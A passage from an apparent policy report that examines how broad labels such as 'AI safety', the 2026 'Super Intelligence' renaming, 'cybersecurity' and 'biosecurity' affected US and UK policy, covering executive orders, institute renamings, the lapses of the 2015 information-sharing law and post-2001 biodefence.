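Most of the order bound only the government. The main exception concerned developers of "dual-use foundation models", general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. They had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences, and report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) lists these duties under safety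 and security, next to the labelling of AI-made content. Misinformation and loss of control therefore shared a heading. A separate national security memorandum dealt with military AI a year later.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their July 2024 platform, arguing that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

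The administration has kept up both complaints. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) claims credit for ending "harmful AI policies" and stopping the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The July 2025 order on biased models has "Woke AI" in its title. This is close to what people at the 2024 advisory committee meeting had feared.

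The revocation also shows that bundling carries a risk unrelated to votes. Because Biden had put the rules on genetic material and discrimination in one document, one signature removed both. Finished work mostly survived. NIST's published guidance stayed available, and the safety institute the Commerce Department had set up there stayed open.

### What came back

Trump's officials later returned to most of the order's subjects, usually under other names.

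| Subject in Biden's order | What the Trump administration did | Heading it used |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models | Replaced compulsory reports with voluntary early access (June 2026) | "Innovation and security" |
| Genetic material made to order | Told officials to revise the screening rules (May 2025) | Safety of biological research |
| AI-made content | Dropped labelling from the tasks of NIST's consortium, and backed the law against sexual deepfakes (2025) | "Take It Down" |
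| Discrimination | Kept tests for federal systems that affect people's rights, but cut the duties specific to discrimination (April 2025) | "High-impact AI" |
| Workers | Promised research on jobs, and retraining (July 2025) | "Empower American workers" |

Genetic screening returned after 15 weeks, but officials then missed their 90-day deadline for revising it. Oversight of the largest models took more than 16 months to return. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, as the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The order allows developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days of access, that some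 industry officials had wanted 14 days, and that the signed version allows up to 30.

The new order is weaker than Biden's because no company has to take part. It also disclaims any power to create licences or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. But companies that do take part give officials the model itself, whereas Biden's order entitled officials to a company's account of its own tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) then measures the model against a secret benchmark to decide whether it counts as a frontier model, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

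Genetic screening and model testing returned to policy, so hostility to "woke AI" did not spread permanently to everything once called AI safety. At most, it delayed them. Compulsory reporting did not return, but this administration has opposed most binding duties on AI companies and would probably have dropped the reporting requirement under any name.

The subjects cut back most were the ones critics had objected to by name. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Officials thus judged the subjects separately, even though they had once shared a label.

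### Britain drops "safety"

Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Labour had taken office in July 2024 and kept the name it inherited from the Conservatives for seven months, so this was not a new government immediately discarding its predecessor's work.

The announcement did narrow the institute's mandate. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The cut was small, because work on bias had never been the institute's main business. It had done some, including a test published in early 2024 in which a language model gave teenagers different career advice depending on how well off their parents were. Ian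 Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the focus had been on security from the start.

Little else changed. Hogarth and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, stayed, and job advertisements after the renaming listed the institute's budget as about £66 million a year. The institute kept testing models for dangerous capabilities with the companies' consent, because it had no legal power to demand access under either name.

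Under its new name, the institute still worked on harms that the word "security" might seem to exclude. Security usually means protection from an attacker, and a system can be misaligned without one, but in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The name was also chosen partly to keep the institute away from arguments about speech, yet its researchers led an experiment on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 language models, published in *Science* that December. The experiment counts as misinformation research because the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

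### Washington drops it too

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre remained part of NIST. Its new tasks included testing foreign models for hidden flaws and opposing burdensome foreign rules on American companies.

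Much of the narrowing came before the new name. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In March *WIRED* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement that left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". NIST also removed the mention of tools for authenticating content or labelling fakes, and asked members to reduce "ideological bias". The institute still had "safety" in its name when NIST dropped misinformation from the consortium's tasks, so the new name cannot have caused that change.

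| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing party | The same since July 2024 | New since January 2025 |
| Mandate lost | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness, and the authentication of content |
| Mandate gained | Criminal misuse | Foreign models, and opposition to foreign rules |
| Leadership | Chair and chief scientist stayed | Director left four months earlier |
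| Budget | About £66 million a year after the change | Small; Congress provided $10 million in 2024 |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Continued | Continued |
| Legal duties on companies | None of its own, before or after | None of its own, before or after |

The two governments kept and dropped much the same things. Britain's governing party had not changed, and Labour had no campaign against "woke AI", so this kind of narrowing can happen without a hostile new party in power at home. But the British case only partly separates the effect of the label from the effect of party, because the governing party had changed in the United States, Britain's most important ally. Three days before the announcement, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had said he was not there to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration.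 The Labour government also wanted a trade deal with Washington.

The minister announced the new name and the narrower mandate together, so nobody can tell what either would have done alone. He may have wanted a narrower institute and picked a name to suit it. The strongest evidence about the name itself comes from work that the announcement neither cut nor promised, such as the alignment fund and the persuasion experiment. That work continued or grew, which suggests that the new name had little effect by itself.

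CAISI still measured some misleading content. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Besides testing their performance and security, it found that they repeated false or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models used for comparison. Officials who had dropped work on misinformation were willing to test for something very similar when they suspected a foreign state was the source, and they classed it as a matter of national security.

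### A new name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation.

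The US executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) comes closer than the institutes' renamings to changing only the name. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. The term therefore covers even an email spam filter. The order gave no agency new powers or money and put no duty on companies.

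The order's most important provision may be the one on definitions. It gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI and explain how it would change the definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the order, gives the deadline as 28 November. No proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, but Kratsios was to send it to the president and may have done so privately.

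Renaming AI as SI would change only the name if Congress kept the existing definition. If Congress replaced that definition with one covering only the most capable systems, programmes for ordinary AI could lose their legal basis. Wiley expects any proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for NIST's work on standards.

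Agencies have adopted the name unevenly. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov page. By 29 October the page was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". But Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported on 6 December that both terms still appear on departments' websites. The State Department describes a supply chain agreement as its main effort on "Super Intelligence" and uses "AI" four times further down the page. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" have "AI" in their names.

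Mixed wording does little harm on web pages, but it is a larger problem for companies that work with several governments. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a developer could have an "SI" clause in a federal contract and an "AI" clause in a Californian one that cover the same software. The developer would need a lawyer to confirm that the clauses have the same scope.

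The new term also conflicts with the older meaning of superintelligence. On 23 September, six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to prohibit "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The order's term, spelled as two words, covers even spam filters. When Trump wrote in November that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", a reader could not tell whether he meant the systems the bill would ban or AI in general.

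The harm most affected is misaligned superintelligence. Before the order, people who feared it had a word that nobody used for hiring software. A federal report on the risks of Super Intelligence could now be about either superintelligence or hiring software. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told followers that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the level of superintelligence. If it does, Congress and the executive branch will use one term for different things, and drafters will have to define it in every bill. There is no sign yet that the confusion has reduced the votes for any measure.

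### The accord and its deadlines

Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the event Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

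On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to lead the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. In 2023 the Commerce Department had led on frontier models. This change is weak evidence that labels decide which agency handles a problem, because the order of June 2026 had already sent model testing to the NSA while officials still called the technology AI.

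The companies and the task force agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

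The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Illinois, by contrast, has made outside audits compulsory. The accord also applies only to its signatories, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

The accord's published commitments deal mainly with loss of control. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "monitor the alignment of models" and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The commitments it describes do not cover misinformation or autonomous weapons. Despite its broad name, the accord is therefore narrow, and although it reaches the right companies early enough, it cannot compel them.

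In 2025 this administration took "safety" out of its AI institute's name, and in September 2026 the president called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". But in December his staff announced in a White House statement that companies would hire auditors to monitor "model safety". The word was evidently still usable on the right, and it reappeared once it referred to models breaking into computers rather than to what they said about politics.

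## What did the label "cybersecurity" do to policy?

The renamings of AI safety are too recent to show how an umbrella term affects policy over decades, but "cybersecurity" has been an official term for more than twenty years and covers harms almost as varied. The label has helped produce an agency, common standards and several laws. One of those laws has lapsed twice, and it has no long-term renewal, partly because of a dispute over misinformation.

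### From computer security to cybersecurity

In the 1970s and 1980s specialists usually spoke of "computer security", a fairly exact term for protecting three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, integrity means that nobody can alter it without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records violates confidentiality, an intruder who changes a patient's recorded blood type violates integrity, and a gang that locks the records for ransom violates availability. The definition doesn't depend on who the attackers are or what they want.

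Computer scientists began to use "cyber security" in the early 1990s for the weaknesses of networked computers. Others then argued that attacks through those networks could cripple a whole society, and the term came to cover crime, espionage, war, and sabotage of power grids and other infrastructure. At times it has also covered harmful content, such as terrorist propaganda and false claims about elections. In *Strategic Cyber Security*, a book from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, Geers describes this as a change from a technical discipline to a strategic concept.

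Estonia's experience shows how much the name can matter. In spring 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic for about three weeks. Some commentators called it the first war in cyberspace, but in the older vocabulary of computer security it was a long loss of availability. The only person an Estonian court convicted was a student, who paid a fine of about $1,600. Depending on what it was called, the same event could justify a military alliance's involvement, a police investigation or a bigger budget for servers.

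### Two ideas of security

*Where Computer Security Meets National Security* (Nissenbaum, 2005) warned that "computer security" and "cybersecurity" lead to different policies. The first comes from computer science and centres on individual users. The second reflects the concerns of national security agencies and corporate owners of intellectual property, and it covers people who use networks to spread dangerous messages as well as attacks on infrastructure. Cybersecurity in this broad sense therefore included harmful content well before the arguments about election misinformation.

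Nissenbaum compared the two using "securitization", a theory from the Copenhagen School of international relations. On this theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to a group's survival and the audience accepts the claim. The government can then take measures that people would normally resist, such as secret surveillance.

*Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, by Lacy and Prince, discusses a 2009 article by Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum as a way to understand a field that runs from individual cybercrime to national security. Hansen and Nissenbaum found three ways in which people connect the two. First, people describe chains of disaster in which one breach brings down power, banking and hospitals together. Second, they present the subject as one that only technical experts can judge, which makes political choices look like engineering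 decisions. Third, they tie the danger to everyday habits. For example, a user opens an infected attachment, a criminal takes over the laptop, and thousands of such laptops flood a bank until its payments stop. The careless user then looks like a danger to the nation as well as a victim.

Hijacked computers can threaten national security, as they did when they supplied some of the traffic in the cyberattacks on Estonia. But this link can justify treating every user as a national security problem. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars, made this complaint about a 2008 report by a think tank commission, which urged the next US president to protect cyberspace with "all instruments of national power". The scholars thought that people on the internet mostly face crime and vandalism, and that national security was the wrong basis for rewriting all the laws. A later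 event partly supported the commission's view. In 2021 a criminal gang's ransomware led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline to the American east coast to shut it down for several days, so an ordinary crime had national effects.

The two ideas can also require opposite actions. If an agency finds a flaw in widely used software, computer security requires it to tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone. An intelligence service may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company in 2017. Hackers published the agency's tool that spring, and others built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Guha and colleagues found the same kind of value conflict in AI regulation. Calling both activities "cybersecurity"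 made the conflict easier to overlook.

### The broad bill of 2012

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 combined much of cybersecurity policy in one bill. Its main Senate sponsors, Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, wanted security standards for privately owned infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The bill also included legal protection for companies that share information about attacks, new rules for federal networks, and provisions on research and workforce training.

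The US Chamber of Commerce and most Republicans opposed the standards as a burden on business. In July the sponsors made them voluntary and offered some legal protection to companies that met them. But on 2 August the Senate voted 52 to 46 to end debate, eight votes short of the 60 required, and a second attempt in November also fell short, 51 to 47.

This looks like the invented legislature's Case B, in which one disliked measure causes popular ones to fail. Both sides wanted some version of information sharing, which Senator John McCain's rival Republican bill also contained, but it failed along with the standards. Sharing would not have passed easily on its own, though. The House passed a separate sharing bill in April 2012, but the White House threatened to veto it over privacy, and the Senate never took it up. Senators also wanted to use the broad bill to force votes on unrelated subjects,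 including the repeal of President Obama's health care law. Bundling was only one of several obstacles, and the strictness of the original standards had probably created more opposition than bundling did.

### Standards without a statute

The standards came back without Congress in February 2013, when President Obama ordered NIST, which later housed the AI safety institute, to write a voluntary framework with industry. NIST published it a year later. It sorted the work of defence into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, so presidents of both parties had backed it. The 2024 version added a sixth function, "govern", and is meant for organisations of every kind.

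The framework is the best evidence that a broad label can produce a policy that fits the different threats it covers. A hospital protects itself from thieves, spies and saboteurs in much the same way, by listing its machines, limiting who can log in, watching for intruders and keeping backups. One instrument can therefore serve several targets, as Tinbergen's rule allows. The framework does nothing about false content, since these measures don't stop a voter from believing a forged recording. It is also voluntary, so the companies that most need it can ignore it.

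### What the 2015 law could do

Legislators who still wanted a statute turned to information sharing alone. In a June 2015 speech (Congressional Record, 2015), Senator Dianne Feinstein called the new proposal "a first-step bill" and said an earlier version had never received a vote. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act passed the Senate 74 to 21 in October and became law in December as part of a large spending package.

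According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the law lets companies share signs of an attack with each other and with the government. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must remove personal information first. The law protects companies that share from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, and exempts the information they share from public disclosure.

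The Department of Homeland Security runs a system for the exchange. A participant that finds a website that infects visitors' computers can send the address to the department's server, which automatically forwards it to the other participants' equipment so they can block the site before any of their staff visit it. The law also protects sharing by other means, such as through an industry group.

It is hard to establish how much sharing the law caused. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of the indicators in the automated system come from government agencies, although the purpose was to get companies to share. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators in the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal agency stopped contributing. Companies may share much more through industry groups, but no public count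 covers all of it. Supporters point to particular successes. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the Senate that the department used the law in its response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies.

The table sets the law against the harms that the label joins.

| Harm | What sharing can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Warn later targets about a known fraud site or ransomware | Help the first victim, or a clinic with nobody to act on the warning |
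| Espionage | Expose a spy's known tools to other targets | Reveal a method that nobody has noticed |
| Sabotage | Warn other operators of similar systems | Repair old equipment that was never built to resist attack |
| War | Give some early warning | Deter a state or answer its attack |
| Harmful content | Almost nothing | Stop a false claim, which needs no break-in |

The Congressional Research Service adds that the law's definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems, routers or AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update. The law fits its modest purpose reasonably well. It would be a mismatch only if Congress had offered it as a solution to every problem labeled cybersecurity, but Feinstein presented it as a beginning.

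### An agency and a duty to report

In November 2018 Congress turned the National Protection and Programs Directorate, part of the Department of Homeland Security, into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Officials had long complained that the old name didn't make clear what the office did, and both chambers approved the change without a recorded vote. The new agency's budget grew by 50% over five years, according to C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication. The clearer name probably made it easier to ask for money, but large cyberattacks in 2020 and 2021 would have helped the agency under any name.

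In 2022, a year after the pipeline attack, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires certain companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Such a mandate would have been unlikely to pass a decade earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service, the indicators shared under the earlier law can prevent an attack, while the reports required by the 2022 act help officials learn from one that has already happened.

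The reporting duty cannot bind anyone until the agency finishes its detailed rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the agency missed its October 2025 deadline and that the rule had been under White House review since 1 October 2026. A voluntary law preceded a stricter one, as supporters of "salami tactics" would hope, but eleven years after the voluntary law, the stricter one still had no effect. Congress has never passed the general infrastructure standards that the 2012 bill first proposed.

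### How misinformation entered the agency's work

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began addressing misinformation through its work on election security. In January 2017, after Russian interference in the presidential election, the Department of Homeland Security classified voting systems as critical infrastructure, and protecting them became cybersecurity work. Officials then reasoned that false claims about voting could also damage elections. In 2020 CISA published corrections of election rumours and forwarded some election officials' reports of misleading posts to social media companies, which decided how to respond.

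Brandon Wales, then the agency's executive director, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, that the agency "does not and has never censored speech". He said the work gave the public accurate information and supported election officials of all parties. The Senate Commerce Committee argued that neither the agency's "critical infrastructure" function nor its "cybersecurity" function gave it authority over Americans' speech. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the federal government's contacts with platforms had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

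By 2023, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and determined critic of the agency, had blocked at least 11 cybersecurity bills over alleged censorship, according to *Cybersecurity Legislation Stymied By One Legislator* (Today's General Counsel, 2023), which summarises a *Washington Post* report. In November 2024 he promised to try to stop the agency "from censoring speech" (Livesay, 2024, *Sen. Paul sees addressing censorship as key component of CISA oversight efforts*). Two months later he became chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, which handles bills on both the agency and information sharing.

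### The renewal fight

The 2015 law was due to expire on 30 September 2025. The Trump administration, industry groups and many members of both parties wanted to renew it. WUKY's *National cybersecurity law may be extended with new 'anti-censorship' provision* (2025) reports that, in a July 2025 committee meeting, Paul agreed to a renewal but said the law had to "specifically prohibit CISA from getting involved in political speech". CISA here means the agency, which shares its acronym with the 2015 law.

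Paul's draft bill of September 2025 would have renewed the sharing law for two years and enacted a "Free Speech Protection Act" (Friedman, 2025, *Sen. Paul floats draft bill to reauthorize CISA 2015*). The dispute went beyond speech, because the draft would also have removed the exemption from public disclosure. It would also have ended legal protection for companies whose security incidents broke their own privacy policies or user agreements (Axios, 2025, *Rand Paul's last-minute demands push key cybersecurity law to the brink*). Industry objected strongly to that change. Paul cancelled the committee session on the draft, and the law expired during a fight over government funding.

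| Date | What happened to the 2015 law |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 |

Each extension of the law came in a government funding bill, most recently a stopgap (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Both lapses happened during government shutdowns (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*). Putting the law into larger packages got it renewed, but also made it depend on budget disputes unrelated to hacking. The February extension covered the earlier gap retroactively (Wiley Connect, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*),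 but a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share information could not have counted on that.

During the first lapse, Democratic senators repeatedly asked for unanimous consent to renew the law for ten years, including on 16, 21 and 28 October. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Paul objected on those three days without giving a reason. But CyberScoop's *Sen. Peters tries another approach to extend expired cyber threat information-sharing law* (2025) quotes his spokesperson saying that month that a longer renewal "will need robust free speech protections included".

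Paul repeated the condition a year later. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Paul as saying an amendment to stop the government from pressuring Twitter and Facebook would secure support for a long renewal. The article connects the demand to Paul's anger over the agency's efforts to influence the moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. So objections to the agency's past work on misinformation helped hold up the renewal, although Paul also wanted other changes.

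This is probably the clearest recorded case of objections to misinformation work spilling over to an unrelated protection. The sharing law gives no one power over social media posts. The administration that ended the agency's disinformation work supported the law, yet the objection continued after that work had ended.

### Did the name cause it?

Paul and other legislators may have confused the law with the agency because the two share an acronym. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "some people think that's a reauthorization of the agency" and complained of having to correct the chairman repeatedly, so in October 2025 he renamed the bill the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. The House version also has a new name, the Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act.

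The new name made no visible difference. Paul had already objected on the Senate floor to Peters's earlier attempts to extend the law, and he objected at least three more times after Peters introduced the renamed bill. This is a small natural experiment, but it involves only one senator, who already knew the subject well, and the new title could still have reassured colleagues who had paid less attention. Paul's insistence makes more sense as leverage. In January 2025, before the renewal fight began, *Dr. Rand Paul Introduces Free Speech Protection Act* (2025), from his Senate office, had announced a bill against censorship by any federal employee, and a popular law with a deadline was a good vehicle for it.

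Paul had that leverage because one department runs the sharing system and houses the agency that worked on election rumours, and one Senate committee oversees both. His grievance was about misinformation, but he chaired the committee that had to approve the sharing law. If an election authority had handled the rumours, the dispute would probably have gone to a different committee. The label mattered indirectly, because it had helped to bring these jobs together years earlier, and changing it in 2025 didn't separate them.

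Senate procedure made one person's objection unusually powerful. Nextgov's *House panel advances bill to extend bedrock cyber info-sharing law* (2025) reports that some House Republicans shared the worry about censorship, but the Homeland Security Committee still unanimously approved a renewal through 2035, according to Roll Call. The case is therefore better evidence that a controversial harm can help an opponent block a protection than that it turns most legislators against the protection.

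The practical damage seems modest so far. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. The security chief of the health sector's sharing group said the first lapse had almost no effect on its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Many companies already had agreements and habits that a short lapse did not disrupt, but a longer lapse might disrupt them. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want a ten-year renewal, partly because AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack.

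The House put a ten-year extension into its defence bill, much like the one in the Great American AI Act, but the Senate's version does not include one. Unless Congress acts, the law will expire for a third time on 11 December 2026. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Paul will lose the chairmanship. But any senator can still refuse unanimous consent, and a renewal would then need several days of floor time, which Republican leaders have not been willing to give it.

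## What did the label "biosecurity" do to policy?

Most harms called cybersecurity problems involve an attacker. "Biosecurity" also covers laboratory accidents and naturally occurring diseases, so the causes of its harms vary more. The effects are more alike, since a hospital needs the same tests, beds and antibiotics for plague patients whether the bacteria came from a terrorist or a flea. American biosecurity policy since 2001 has worked best where it used that overlap.

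### Four meanings of one word

Koblentz (2010), in *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, found four definitions in use:

- Agricultural officials used the word first, for keeping pests and diseases away from crops and livestock. New Zealand's Biosecurity Act 1993 has this meaning. An airport inspector there who confiscates a traveller's apple is doing biosecurity work.
- In the late 1990s, fear of terrorism led laboratories to use the word for guarding dangerous microbes against loss, theft and misuse. "Biosafety" means protecting people from the microbes, though some languages have only one word for both.
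- A US advisory board created in 2004 used it for the oversight of research that could help someone make a weapon, even if no microbe ever leaves the laboratory.
- The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, adopted the broadest meaning, which takes in the misuse of biology, accidents and natural epidemics.

Koblentz, a political scientist, favoured the broad definition but listed its dangers. Officials might struggle to set priorities among so many threats. Too many interested groups could paralyse policy, or agree only on the weakest measure they could all accept, an example of the dilution route. But a shared term also lets doctors, soldiers and biologists plan together and helps officials notice when a measure against one danger increases another.

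To make the broad term usable, Koblentz sorted the threats by their source and by whom they mainly endanger.

| Source | Mainly endangers states | Mainly endangers individuals and communities |
|---|---|---|
| States | Biological warfare | Attacks on rebels and dissidents |
| Terrorists, criminals and scientists | Bioterrorism; research that others could misuse | Crimes with germs or toxins; laboratory accidents |
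| Nature | Pandemics | Everyday infectious diseases |

Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of most of these events, because few have ever happened. Koblentz therefore recommended measures that help against the largest number of threats, or against the most likely ones. The main example was disease surveillance, because early detection limits the damage from any outbreak. Koblentz also warned that advocates tend to exaggerate how much the measures against different threats overlap.

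Borrowing a method from another field can fail too. In 2001 the US military began protecting its research microbes with a system modelled on the one for its nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure uranium and detect it from a distance, but a thief could grow millions of bacteria from a few stolen ones, and the inventory would still look complete.

### Calling AIDS a security threat

In January 2000 the UN Security Council discussed HIV/AIDS in Africa, the first time it had discussed a health problem as a threat to international security. Between 2000 and 2007, yearly international spending on AIDS in developing countries rose from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Peter Piot, who led the UN's AIDS programme, credited the increase partly to governments coming to see AIDS as a matter of national security.

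Most of the security argument turned out to be wrong. Analysts had feared, for example, that AIDS would leave armies unable to supply peacekeepers, but the number of UN peacekeepers grew from 18,000 in 2000 to more than 90,000 in 2009. The label still seems to have drawn attention and money to a disease that was killing millions. It was not the only factor, since the price of AIDS drugs also fell steeply in those years, which made treatment programmes affordable. The extra money paid for what patients needed, so the policy fit the problem even though much of the reasoning behind it was mistaken.

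### After the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's main biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges.

Congress first responded by tightening control of laboratories. A 1996 law already required the health department to list dangerous microbes and toxins, called "select agents", and regulate their transfer. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 greatly strengthened these rules. Laboratories that merely kept a listed agent now had to register, and their staff needed government security checks.

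The rules suit the threat of theft by an outsider, since they bind the laboratories that hold the microbes and apply before anyone is hurt. They are less suited to the case that prompted them because, if the FBI was right, the culprit already had authorised access and more than twenty years of experience with anthrax. The rules do nothing to stop a natural outbreak and may slow preparation for one. *Pathogen Security* describes a warning from the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such controls could hinder research on treatments and leave society more vulnerable.

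Dias and colleagues (2010), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, looked for this kind of damage in published research on anthrax and Ebola. The numbers of papers and authors both grew after 2002, so the rules had not driven scientists out of the field as a whole. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before. Some of that increase probably came from the sudden growth in funding, which paid for new buildings and equipment as well as experiments, rather than from the rules.

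The new money also increased the danger from accidents and insiders. By 2009 more than 14,000 people worked in over 1,300 American high-containment laboratories. Koblentz noted that the government had tightened security rules for these laboratories in 2002 but had not given similar attention to their safety rules. A broad definition should help officials see this kind of trade-off, but they missed it while they concentrated on terrorism.

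Congress also wanted vaccines and drugs against possible weapons. Companies had little reason to develop them, because almost nobody buys an anthrax vaccine in ordinary times. Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, promised companies a buyer. Sell and Watson (2013) list its appropriations as $890 million, $2.5 billion and $2.2 billion, or about $5.6 billion in all. The first large contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, was worth about $877 million. The government cancelled it in 2006 without receiving a dose.

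BioShield was narrow, but its design suited its purpose. A guaranteed purchase is a sensible policy for a product with no other market, and the cancelled contract shows only that the product was hard to make. BioShield's weakness was that it paid for products against agents that officials had judged to be threats to national security, so it offered little against a virus that nobody had yet discovered.

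### How the money divided

The share of biodefence money that went to natural disease depends on how it is counted. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense, Fiscal Years 2001-2009* (2008) counted nearly $50 billion that the government had spent or allocated against biological weapons since 2001, across 11 departments and agencies. Sell and Watson instead sorted programmes by their stated aims.

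| Proposed US biodefence budget, fiscal year 2014 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
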